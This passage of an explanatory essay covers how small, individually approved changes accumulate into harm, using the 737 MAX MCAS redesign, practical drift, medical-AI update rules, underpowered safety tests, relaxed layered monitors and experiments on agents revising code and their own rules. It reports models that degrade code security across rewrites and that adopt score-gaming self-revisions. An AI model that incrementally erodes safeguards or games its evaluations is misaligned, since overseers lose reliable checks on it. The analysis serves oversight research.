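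The first version of MCAS had a narrow role. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it could act only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet. It activated only when both the G-force and the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

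Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit on stabilizer movement to 2.5 degrees. At low speed the air pushes less hard on the tail, so the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. An aircraft can also stall at low speed without much G-force, and The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the new version of MCAS no longer required high G-force to activate.

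Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one on any flight. In the first version of MCAS, a broken sensor could have activated the system only if the aircraft was also in a high-G manoeuvre. Boeing later removed that condition, so a broken sensor alone could activate MCAS.

Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on a military tanker. It used at least two sensors and could move the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the control column.

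### Which assessments Boeing did not redo

Several documents and tests were still based on the earlier MCAS after the redesign. An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed role. Indonesian investigators found that the new limit let MCAS move the stabilizer much further than the original safety assessment had specified, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

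Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as a "major" failure, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The Indonesian investigators, quoted by AirInsight, noted that this rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. As a result, Boeing did not use a flight simulator to test the full 2.5-degree movement at low speed or repeated false activations, according to Airline Ratings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

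In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would normally react within about four seconds. Between 2015 and 2018, its engineers copied both the result and the assumption, almost word for word, into six versions of an internal document. The assessment covered only the tight turns that MCAS was first meant for, but the wording stayed the same when the limit quadrupled. The House committee found no sign that anyone at Boeing had told the FAA about the ten-second result.

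An FAA official also approved leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing about the redesign. Boeing's senior managers for the MAX approved the redesign on the morning of March 30, 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the official for permission to omit MCAS from the manual, and the official agreed. The omission was easier to justify under the old design, because pilots would almost never have encountered the software. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about the redesign when he wrote to the official.

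Boeing's engineers also asked about parts of the combination. In December 2015, one asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, in which MCAS repeatedly counteracted a pilot's adjustments, another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a meeting that month concluded that no redesign was needed, and described MCAS as "small in comparison" with other systems that would react to the same failure. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also judged that repeated activation would be no worse than a single activation.

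### How the parts of MCAS combined

The FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the power over the stabilizer as separate safety issues, but each was dangerous mainly because of the others. If MCAS had compared two sensors, it could have ignored a false reading. If it had acted only once, the pilots would have faced one movement of 2.5 degrees, but it activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight. When investigators tried the failure in a simulator, the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter. Two activations of the final version could move the stabilizer 5 degrees, while the first version would have needed more than eight to move it that far (though each degree has more effect at high speed).

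The sensor failure also set off warnings and produced false readings of speed and altitude. The NTSB found that Boeing had not evaluated how pilots would respond to an MCAS activation accompanied by all these alerts. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a familiar fault in the stabilizer's motor, but that fault doesn't normally come with so many seemingly unrelated alarms.

MCAS was not the only cause of the crashes. Indonesian investigators also criticised Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and the company that supplied the faulty sensor. Malaysiakini reports that Nurcahyo Utomo, one of the investigators, counted nine contributing factors and said the accident might not have happened if any one of them had been absent.

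The way Boeing and the FAA divided the work made it harder to see how the changes combined. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Documents about MCAS were split between two of the plans, and FAA staff received information about it piecemeal. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the design without knowing that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

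Boeing caused some of this ignorance. In 2013, employees recorded a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of MCAS's expanded role many times and that FAA staff had watched MCAS operate in test flights. An FAA draft review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in the information but no breach of the rules, which Congress tightened in 2020. A reviewer could reasonably have approved what Boeing's documents described, but Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS look minor.

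Barkett and colleagues interpret the MAX as a case of Vaughan's normalization of deviance, because Boeing judged each change to MCAS acceptable. The commercial pressure fits that account, but the rest fits less well. NASA accepted more damage to the O-rings because earlier damage had caused no disaster, whereas Boeing had no comparable record for MCAS on the MAX, which had not yet carried a passenger. Boeing explicitly decided to raise the limit in a single step, and the main failure was that people kept using assessments of the earlier version.

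### Practical drift and the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

Changes in how separate groups work can also combine dangerously. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and an Air Force radar plane was directing traffic in the area. Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational researcher, studied the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000) and introduced the term "practical drift" for the way local practice slowly moves away from written procedure.

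The fighters and helicopters were enforcing a no-fly zone and supporting relief work for the Kurds. Under the written rules, fighters had to search the zone before other aircraft entered. But the Army's helicopter crews often went in first, because their missions changed at short notice and they flew low and slowly. They also stayed on the radio frequency meant for traffic outside the zone, and used one electronic identification code everywhere, although the Air Force's orders specified a different code inside the zone. These habits had caused no disaster for about three years because the helicopters and fighters seldom dealt with each other directly.

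On the day of the accident, the F-15 pilots believed that no friendly aircraft had entered the zone before them. They could not hear the helicopters on the frequency the fighters were using. When they checked electronically for the code that friendly aircraft should use there, they got no answer. They flew past for a closer look, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and fired.

Snook explains this with a model in four stages. Planners first write rules for the most demanding case, in which every group depends closely on the others. Groups then apply the rules on ordinary days, when they work mostly apart and parts of the procedure look unnecessary. Each group gradually replaces those parts with habits that suit its own task. Finally, the groups have to work closely together again, and each acts as though the others still follow the written rules. The F-15 pilots relied on a rule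 that the helicopter crews had long since stopped following.

Each habit was safe only while the groups stayed apart. An inspector who visited the helicopter unit would have found experienced crews whose way of working had served them well, and might have found much the same at the fighter squadron. The inspector would have had to compare the two units' assumptions about each other to see the danger.

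As with Alaska Airlines, though, drift does not explain everything. The F-15 pilots misidentified the helicopters by sight. Members of the radar plane's crew had been in contact with the helicopters earlier but did not warn the fighters. If either check had worked, the two units' incompatible habits might have continued unnoticed.

### Why no single measurement gave a warning

When a safety margin shrinks gradually, something measurable gets worse before the accident, as O-ring damage did at NASA. A combination of changes, by contrast, can become dangerous while every part still works as its own team expects. The MAX carried passengers for 17 months without a fatal crash because the final version of MCAS was deadly only when a sensor failed. The increase in how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, was on record, but it was not alarming by itself because pilots routinely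 move the stabilizer further.

The Nimrod is a less clear example, because one measurement did get worse. Recorded fuel leaks rose from about 10 a year in 1983 to about 40 by 2006, although the fleet had shrunk. *XV230 Chapter 13*, UKMAMS OBA's reproduction of a chapter of the inquiry's report, criticises managers for not monitoring the trend. If a leaking coupling caused the fire, monitoring might have prompted repairs in time. But the inquiry thought it more likely that fuel had overflowed during refuelling and run into the bay, and a count of leaks would not have revealed that risk or the danger from the hot pipe.

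The retailer in the running example falls between the two patterns. Its longer timeout and higher refund limit were unaffordable only together. Anyone who calculated the worst possible loss using both settings would have seen the problem as soon as the refund limit rose. On the Nimrod, the corresponding figure was the chance of a fire in that bay. To estimate it, an engineer first had to realise that the refuelling equipment and the air-conditioning had to be considered together.

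Perrow argued that accidents like these are close to unavoidable in complex systems, because the parts can interact in more ways than anyone can examine. The records give some reason to doubt this, since test crews had seen the Nimrod's fuel reach the danger area and Boeing's engineers had asked about both the single sensor and the repeated activations. But the investigators who searched those records already knew which combination had killed people, and the engineers did not. On the Nimrod, the fatal hazard was one entry in a long list, 40 percent of which was still open.

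## Why a test of each change can pass a harmful sequence

A company could test every change competently, never waive a requirement, and still end up with a worse system than it started with. Before the Challenger and Alaska Airlines 261 accidents, people compared each step with the one before. Some of them also judged badly, but better judgement would not have removed the whole problem, because small losses can add up even when each one is acceptable by itself. The clearest account of how this happens comes from medical statistics, where researchers often have to decide whether a new treatment is close enough to an old one.

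### An approval rule for updates to medical AI

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was considering letting makers of medical AI update their products without a new review each time, if they followed a procedure agreed in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) models such a procedure as fully automatic. At regular intervals the maker proposes a new version. The procedure tests it on recent patient data and either rejects it or approves it to replace the version in use.

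The main example is software that detects a disease and is scored on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it correctly flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Under the approval rule, a new version is acceptable if it is not worse on any measure by more than a set margin and is better on at least one. Let m<sub>k</sub>(f) be the score of version f on measure k, and let ε<sub>k</sub> be the margin for that measure. An update from f to f′ is acceptable if m<sub>k</sub>(f′) ≥ m<sub>k</sub>(f) − ε<sub>k</sub> for every k, and m<sub>k</sub>(f′) > m<sub>k</sub>(f) for at least one k.

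The rule is sensible for a single update, because almost any change to a model makes it slightly worse at something, and a rule with no margin would block many worthwhile improvements. But the rule is not *transitive*. Version B can be an acceptable update to A, and C an acceptable update to B, when C is not an acceptable update to A.

Suppose the margin is 5 points and version A scores 80 percent on both measures. Version B loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity, so it passes. Compared with B, version C loses 2.5 points of specificity and gains 1.25 points of sensitivity, so it passes too. But C scores 78.75 percent on both measures, 1.25 points below A. Each further pair of updates like these lowers both measures by another 1.25 points. After 20 updates, the software would score 67.5 percent on each, even though every update satisfied the rule.

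Drug researchers call this kind of decline *bio-creep*. Once a good treatment exists, they often test a new drug against it in a *non-inferiority trial*, which tests whether the new drug is worse by more than a set margin. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper about migraine drugs, describes how a chain of such trials can go wrong. One trial finds drug B non-inferior to drug A, and a later trial finds drug C non-inferior to B, but nobody has checked how much of A's advantage over a placebo is left in C. The paper recommends basing the margin partly on the original placebo trials, which amounts to using a fixed baseline.

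It is less clear how often bio-creep has happened to real drugs. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected the margins from 174 trials and simulated which treatments would pass under them. Their middle scenario assumed that 69 percent of new treatments are truly less effective than the standard one. A treatment that passed the median trial then had a 56 percent chance of being less effective, so the margins screened out some inferior treatments but not most of them. The 56 percent figure depends on that assumption, and Gladstone and Vach did not follow any chain of drugs over time.

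Sloppy trials make such chains more likely. When patients switch to the treatment they were not assigned, the two groups become more alike, which makes it easier for a new treatment to pass a non-inferiority trial, though it makes success harder in most other experiments. If 10 percent of patients switch, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*.

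### Which earlier version to test against

Feng and colleagues compared policies that test a proposal against different earlier versions. One uses the current version, a moving baseline. Another uses the first approved version, a fixed baseline. A stricter policy requires the proposal to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far.

In one simulation, the maker's proposals got steadily worse. As in the example above, each proposal was worse than the approved version by half the margin on one measure and better by a quarter of the margin on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated. The simulation ran for 200 rounds with a margin of 5 points, and the researchers repeated it 50 times. In another simulation, proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between 10 rounds of decline and 10 of improvement. The table gives the average results for sensitivity, and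 those for specificity were almost the same.

| A new version must be acceptable compared with | Updates approved, steady decline | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rising and falling proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No updates allowed) | 0 | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The current version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 1.2 | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 1.0 | 77.8% | 79.9% |

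During the steady decline, both measures fell by about 7 points under the policy of testing against the current version. That policy approved only about nine of some 200 proposals, but those were enough to cause the drop. The other two policies typically approved one update and then stopped, because a second would have produced a version worse than the first on both measures.

The last column shows the weakness of testing only against the first version. That version was poor, at just under 70 percent, and the early updates improved on it so much that later versions could lose much of the gain and still beat it. This policy approved about 42 updates and finished 5 points below the other two. Testing against the current version worked well here, apparently because both measures fell together, and a version must be better on at least one measure to pass.

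A fixed baseline therefore only prevents a deployment from becoming less safe than the baseline version. If a team halves the rate of harmful errors in the first year but keeps testing against the launch version, later changes can bring the rate back up to its launch level and still pass the approval test.

Testing each proposal against every approved version avoids both problems but slows improvement. In a simulation where each proposal was 4 points better than the version in use, sensitivity over the run averaged 75.3 percent under this policy, 77.1 percent when proposals were tested only against the current version, and 79.0 percent when every proposal was approved without a test.

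This policy also has to account for the number of tests, because any test will sometimes pass a version that it should reject. If the chance of that is 5 percent each time and a maker submits 20 unacceptable versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 64 percent. The policy therefore limits bad approvals, in the simulations to an average of at most 0.2 in any 15 rounds. Feng and colleagues concluded that the policy could not maintain such a limit indefinitely without a large loss in performance. They suggested that human experts carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

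A team can also replace its fixed baseline now and then, for example after a major redesign, if it keeps count of what each replacement may cost. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proves a simple limit. The total loss since the first baseline can be no larger than the tolerance of the latest test plus the sum of the tolerances allowed at each replacement. With a tolerance of 1 point throughout, a team that never replaces its baseline can lose at most 1 point, and a team that has replaced it four times can lose 5. An ordinary moving baseline is the extreme case, in which every update is a replacement and the limit grows by a point each time. (The limit holds as long as none of the tests has erred, and Lonkar's method budgets for that risk across the whole series.)

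Both papers assume that the test population stays the same. If it doesn't, scores from different years are not comparable, and a drop might reflect harder cases instead of a worse model. Feng and colleagues simulated a case in which the ranking of the versions kept changing, so an update could look better when tested and be worse soon afterwards. Even under the strictest policy, sensitivity averaged 68.7 percent over the run, lower than the 71.2 percent for the first version left unchanged. A retailer whose customers start asking about medicines would face the same problem. To compare the two versions, it would have to run the old one on the new questions, which is possible only if someone has kept it working.

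### When each loss is too small to detect

In Feng and colleagues' simulations, the updates that reduced performance stayed within the margin, so the rule allowed them by design. A harmful sequence can also pass because the test is too weak to detect the individual losses.

Suppose a safety test uses 1,000 items, such as requests the model should refuse, and the deployment passes 95 percent of them. Each update lowers the true pass rate by 0.3 percentage points, or three more failures per 1,000 items. Before each release, the team runs the old and new versions on separate random samples of 1,000 items and flags the update if the new version does significantly worse in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

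With samples of this size, the measured scores of two equally good versions typically differ by about 1 point in either direction by chance. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, the test must fail a change only if the measured drop is at least about 1.6 points. A true loss of 0.3 points reaches that threshold only about 9 percent of the time.

| Updates so far | True pass rate | Chance that a test against the previous version flags the latest update | Chance that a test against the original flags it |
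|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7% | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 93.5% | 9% | 42% |
| 10 | 92.0% | 8% | 86% |
| 20 | 89.0% | 8% | over 99.9% |

After 20 updates, the deployment fails 11 percent of the items, up from 5 percent at launch. A test against the original version uses the same number of items and the same significance threshold as a test of one update, but the loss to be detected is 6 points instead of the smaller loss from a single update.

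Over 20 updates, the tests against the previous version would raise 1.6 flags on average. But they would raise one flag on average over 20 harmless updates, so the team could hardly tell the two situations apart. Rejecting every flagged update would not help much, because an agent whose proposals each worsened the result by 0.3 points would need only about 22 attempts to get 20 approved.

The team would need a much larger test, with about 67,000 items for each version, to catch a loss of 0.3 points four times out of five. It would take less work to give both versions the same items and compare their scores item by item, so that neither version gets harder questions by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas. If the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this raises the chance of flagging the update only from 9 to about 11 percent. Teams can do better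 by also averaging several answers to each item, since models often answer the same question differently. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the two methods together can detect differences several times smaller. A fourfold gain would raise the chance of flagging the update from 9 percent to about a third, so the test would still miss most of the updates.

Real tests may be less precise than the example assumes. Miller found that when questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, the true uncertainty can be three times what the usual formula gives. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. If a team's standard error were half the true value, a test meant to flag 5 percent of harmless updates would flag about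 20 percent of them, and staff would have good reason to stop taking the flags seriously.

Another flaw of the test in the example is that it approves an update unless there is evidence of harm, so a smaller or noisier test approves more harmful updates. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an update whose loss for one group of users was slightly more than the company tolerated. A rule of this kind approved it in 92.7 percent of trials with one group to check and in 99.7 percent with 32, because correcting for the number of groups made each check less sensitive. A non-inferiority test, which approves an update only if there is good evidence that the loss is within tolerance, approved it in less than 3 percent of trials.

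A non-inferiority test can reject good updates when data is limited. In the same paper's experiments on images of handwritten digits, it rejected every update, including some that improved average accuracy, because there was too little data to prove them safe. In the 1,000-item example, a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point would approve a harmless update only about a quarter of the time. It would also still let the harmful sequence through eventually, because a loss of 0.3 points is within the margin. Requiring proof for each update stops harmful updates from passing for lack of data, but the rule is still non-transitive, so losses that are each within the margin can add up to more than the margin.

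### Visible gains and unmeasured losses

Every loss so far has been on a measure that somebody tests, but changes can also harm properties that nobody measures. People and agents usually propose changes to improve something they can see, such as cost, speed or the number of complaints. If an unmeasured property tends to get worse as the visible one improves, selecting changes for their visible gains will steadily degrade it, and no approval test will detect the loss. This requires the two properties to conflict, because if they were unrelated, the selected changes would be no worse for the unmeasured property than any others.

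In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) built two AI analysts, one to judge whether two drug products deliver the same dose to the body and one to judge whether a shopping app should launch a new feature. Detecting more real effects can conflict with avoiding false positives (reports of effects that aren't there), because an easy way to detect more is to accept weaker evidence. In each of ten rounds, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update to each analyst, with instructions to detect more real effects and automate more decisions safely.

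The false positive rate was supposed to stay at or below 5 percent. Without the validation method that Sun and colleagues propose, it reached 9.8 percent for the drug analyst and 18.3 percent for the shopping analyst. The method tests each update on newly simulated data with no real effect, so any positive result is an error, and it divides a fixed error budget among all future updates. With the method, the rate stayed at or below 4.5 percent, and the analysts kept 82 and 96 percent of the power to detect real effects that the best valid updates would have given them. In these two examples, most of the gain in power did not depend on the extra false positives.

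Sometimes the visible gain is not real either. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) let small, older models revise their own instructions and keep any revision that raised their score on the same 40 problems. When no real improvement was available, the models still adopted 13 to 21 revisions per run, and 72 to 100 percent of those brought no improvement on fresh problems. The weakest model lost 4.9 points. With enough attempts at the same 40 problems, some revisions will score higher by luck, and each one can have a side effect.

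In an experiment with current models, changes that fixed one failure often damaged something else. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had agents based on GPT-5.6 and Claude models write new rules for themselves after a failure. Before keeping a rule, the system replayed the failed task and up to two tasks that had gone well. It rejected 383 rules based on these replays, and 211 of them had fixed the original failure but damaged something that used to work. A test that replayed only the failed task would have accepted all 211. Because the system checked at most two other tasks, it must have missed some damage too.

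### Safeguards that rely on each other

Deployments often have several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. This gives people a good argument for relaxing any one of them.

A hypothetical company has an automatic monitor and a human review team, each of which misses one harmful action in ten. If their misses are independent, one harmful action in 100 gets past both. The company accepts up to four in 100. The engineers who run the monitor want to reduce false alarms with a looser setting that would miss four in ten. They multiply this by the reviewers' one in ten, get four in 100, and conclude that the change is acceptable. In the same month, the short-staffed review team calculates that it would miss four in ten if it checked fewer cases. It multiplies this by the monitor's documented one in ten and also gets four in 100.

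Each team calculated correctly for the existing system, treating the other safeguard as fixed, so a reviewer who looked at either proposal alone would have found careful reasoning and an accurate figure. Together, the changes let through 16 harmful actions in 100, four times the limit. The true number may well be higher, because this figure assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and a person may well miss the same harmful actions that a monitor misses.

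In 1996, Alaska Airlines extended its intervals for both greasing and wear checks, two related protections, but there is no evidence that anyone there used one extension to justify the other. Good documentation of this pattern in AI deployments is also hard to find, so the argument for it depends mainly on the arithmetic.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Tayebati and colleagues, whose system had two safeguards. One tested each new rule, and the other replayed stored cases under the whole set of rules to catch rules that were harmless separately but harmful together. In one run, the agent's rules grew from 13 to 70, each of which had passed its own test. The agent began the run slightly ahead of an identical agent without such rules and ended it slightly behind. The second safeguard failed to prevent the decline because it replayed only cases where something had once gone wrong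 and checked for a large drop in a single case. The decline was small and spread over many tasks.

This case shows how someone could wrongly approve a rule, expecting a later check to catch any bad combination. It is not an example of mutual reliance as such, because neither safeguard had been relaxed. The decline was also the only statistically clear one among the five runs the researchers tracked this way, and in three of the five the agent's advantage grew as rules accumulated.

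### Was each step really reasonable?

A sequence of changes can end badly even when it is hard to say which change was the mistake. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes such a case. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial starts at 0 and ends at 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, so each week the money seems worth taking. If he always takes it, he ends up rich but in so much pain that he would gladly give back the whole fortune to return to 0.

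The man's preferences form a loop. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn's solution is for him to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stop there, even though one more step will look just as attractive as the previous ones did.

Some philosophers find this unsatisfying. On the standard view of practical reason, it is irrational to turn down an available option that you prefer, and at the stopping point the man still prefers the next setting. His plan also seems arbitrary, since a limit one setting higher would have been as good. One answer is that he considered the whole dial when he made the plan, whereas each weekly choice compares only two settings.

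Another response is that some of the steps must add pain, even if the man can't detect it by comparing neighbouring settings. If each setting felt exactly the same as the next, then 0 would feel exactly the same as 1,000, and it doesn't. In that case, his mistake is to assume that a step adds no pain because he can't notice any.

That mistake is easy to make in software review. In the 1,000-item example, every update lowers the score by 0.3 points, so a reviewer who reads "no significant difference" as "no difference" is wrong 20 times. But a reviewer who understood the test perfectly might approve the same updates, because a useful feature can be worth losing 0.3 points. Whether the twentieth loss is still acceptable depends on the other 19, and the reviewer of a single change has no information about them. Each approval was reasonable given what the reviewer knew, so the fault lies with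 whoever designed a procedure that gives reviewers information about only one change at a time.

Engineers are better placed than Quinn's man because they can usually restore an earlier version and can measure the distance from the original whenever they like, for instance with control charts that add up small changes over time. They can also set a numerical stopping point in advance. The retailer in the running example had set one at $150,000 for a single fault, but nobody recalculated the worst case when the settings changed.

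If someone had recalculated the worst case every time, the harder decision would have come when a proposal raised it to $151,000. No one could show that the last $1,000 made the loss from a fault unbearable, and the proposal might be just as useful as the ones already approved. The Shuttle's boosters had a formal stopping point in 1985, but Lawrence Mulloy waived it for six launches in a row. On Quinn's advice, the retailer should refuse such a proposal even if its engineers can't find anything wrong with it.

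## What experiments find when AI agents make successive changes

Arithmetic shows that small losses can add up unnoticed, but not that AI agents cause them in practice. Researchers can test this by letting an agent repeatedly change its own earlier work, measuring the result after every change, and comparing each version with the first. Few experiments do all of this. Others examine a single change, or test only the start and end of a series, leaving researchers to infer what happens afterwards or in between.

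### Repeated changes to the same code

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers took ten pieces of security-critical code in C and Java, such as a password store and a database query, and checked that none had known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote each piece ten times, each time starting from its previous version. The researchers did this with four kinds of instruction: make the code faster, add features, make it more secure, or simply improve it. They examined all 400 versions with automatic scanners and by hand.

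The code averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities per version in the first two rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, while requests for better security led to 38, often because GPT-4o replaced standard encryption routines with faulty ones of its own.

The paper's abstract instead reports a 37.6 percent increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, cite this as an increase in vulnerabilities of every severity. That can't be right, because the counts in the body of the original paper more than double between the first rounds and the middle ones. The original paper lists critical vulnerabilities by type of instruction but not by round, so readers can't check the 37.6 percent figure.

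The first three rounds differed significantly from the last three, but no round differed significantly from the next. An approval test that compared each version with the previous one would therefore have found little evidence of a change, as in the hypothetical example of a safety test with 1,000 items.

However, the experiment had no approval test, and a competent reviewer would have stopped some of these changes. In the first round of one series, GPT-4o removed bounds checks, which keep a program from writing outside its own memory. In the second round of another, it stopped separating users' input from database commands. These are textbook mistakes, so the experiment shows what happens when nobody reviews the code, not how locally reasonable changes add up. GPT-4o is also a poor guide to current agents, and even its revisions did not always make code less secure. Agyekum and Santos cite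 a later experiment in which 43.7 percent of GPT-4o's chains of revisions had more vulnerabilities than the starting code.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on a task closer to real software development. Each of its 36 programming problems arrives in three to eight instalments. In one, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, and later instalments add other languages and automatic corrections. The agent receives only the current instalment and its own earlier code. It never sees the tests or later requirements, so it has to deal with the consequences of its early decisions.

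The researchers measured what they call *structural erosion*, the extent to which a program's complexity is concentrated in a few functions. They gave each function a weight of *C* × √*L*, where *C* is the number of independent paths through the function and *L* is its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total weight that comes from functions with more than ten paths.

Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs, compared with 53 percent of 473 Python projects written mainly by people. Between the first and last instalments, the average number of complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240. The model had repeated nearly the same few lines for each of seven options when one shared routine would have been enough. A reviewer looking at any one of those options would probably have seen a short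 addition that matched the surrounding code.

Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs as in the typical human project. This comparison is unreliable because each agent step added a whole new feature to a young program, while the human steps were randomly sampled changes from the histories of established projects. The same mismatch may explain the difference in how often erosion rose at all.

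Instructions to avoid clumsy code helped at the start but mostly did not slow the decline. With GPT-5.5, the instructions cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. Only GPT-5.4's code improved from the first instalment to the last.

Tangled code is not necessarily unsafe, and Orlanski and colleagues did not test security, but Shukla and colleagues found some evidence of a connection. In their data, a 10 percent increase in complexity was associated with about 14 percent more vulnerabilities, and complexity still predicted vulnerabilities after they controlled for how many rounds of changes the code had been through. Tangled code is also harder to review, which matters if people are already reading less of it.

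Real projects show a similar loss of quality. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) cites a 2025 study by He and colleagues of projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. The projects produced far more code in the first month, but this increase had disappeared by the third. Warnings from automatic code scanners rose 30 percent and code complexity rose 42 percent, and both increases persisted.

### Repairs against a fixed list of checks

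Repeated changes can also make a system safer, especially when an agent learns after each round which requirements it has failed. Agyekum and Santos studied this in infrastructure as code, using two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, to write configuration files for 458 cloud-computing requests. A scanner called Checkov compared the files with industry security rules, and the model had up to five rounds to fix whatever failed. The researchers tracked 30 individual checks across 5,968 runs.

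On average, the first version passed 73.2 percent of its checks. The figure rose to 83.1 percent after three rounds and 83.4 percent after four, then fell to 82.6 percent after five. Earlier studies reported the best score reached so far, which cannot fall, so they would have missed the drop.

These averages cover different sets of runs, because a run ended once its code passed everything and Checkov could not score code with syntax errors. The first average covers 2,649 runs and the last only 1,029. Since the later averages exclude runs that had already succeeded, they probably understate the improvement, and the final decline may partly reflect which runs remained.

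The repairs also caused regressions. Agyekum and Santos found at least one in 13.8 percent of runs by their inclusive count and in 3.3 percent by their strict count. The two counts differ when, for example, a file sets up two encrypted storage areas and a repair leaves one of them unencrypted. The inclusive count treats this as a regression, but the strict count leaves it out because the encryption check still passes for the other storage area.

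Neither figure is the true rate. The strict count misses real damage, such as the unencrypted storage area in this example. The inclusive count covers cases where nothing got worse, such as a check that passed for one storage area and failed for the other both before and after the repair. Both percentages are also calculated over all 5,968 runs, including those where no regression could be observed. The runs produced only 4,440 pairs of consecutive versions with usable scores, and 5.2 percent of those pairs had a strict regression and 24.8 percent an inclusive one.

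In 44 percent of strict cases of regression, the check passed again later in the run, usually after about one more round. In more than a quarter of all runs, at least one check alternated between passing and failing. This looks more like instability than steady decay.

Regressions usually occurred because the model rewrote whole sections to fix one fault and lost settings that had been correct. Repairs with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. The feedback listed what had failed but not what had already passed, so the model had no reminder to preserve those settings.

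The researchers also ran each configuration only once, and some sequences may combine versions from separate runs. They advise readers to treat 3.3 percent as an order of magnitude. More importantly for drift, the same scanner, Checkov, both guided and scored the repairs. The models improved at what Checkov measures, but the same rewriting could have removed protections that Checkov doesn't check for.

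Roy reports a much longer series with a similarly favourable result. In Roy's system, an agent uses a product as a customer would, fixes whatever breaks and submits the fix to other AI models for review. A repeatable set of tests then checks that the product is at least as good as before, and the system pauses if quality falls. Over seven weeks, agents working on two products completed more than 285 rounds and merged more than 1,094 pull requests. The tests detected no regressions, and the pass rates of the main quality checks, which started between 76 and 91 percent, rose to 100 percent.

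Roy built the system and is the only author, and "no regressions" means only that its tests detected none. Roy also describes a feature that did not work at all even though it had passed 38 smaller tests. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that long series of agent-written changes always make software worse. It is less reassuring about properties that nobody thought to test. In the running example, tests of whether the retailer's customers could chat and get refunds would have passed after all four changes.

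### How insecure code spreads

An agent that writes new code usually reads the existing code first and follows its conventions. Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether agents also copy security flaws. They chose 20 places in five open-source C and C++ projects where the original programmers had made a dangerous memory error. They deleted the code at each place and asked an agent to write it again.

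The researchers set each task in two versions of a project. In one, similar code elsewhere in the project included the safety check that would prevent the error. In the other, that code mostly or entirely lacked the check. The agent could have worked out the safe solution in both cases. The researchers then ran an attack known to exploit the original error.

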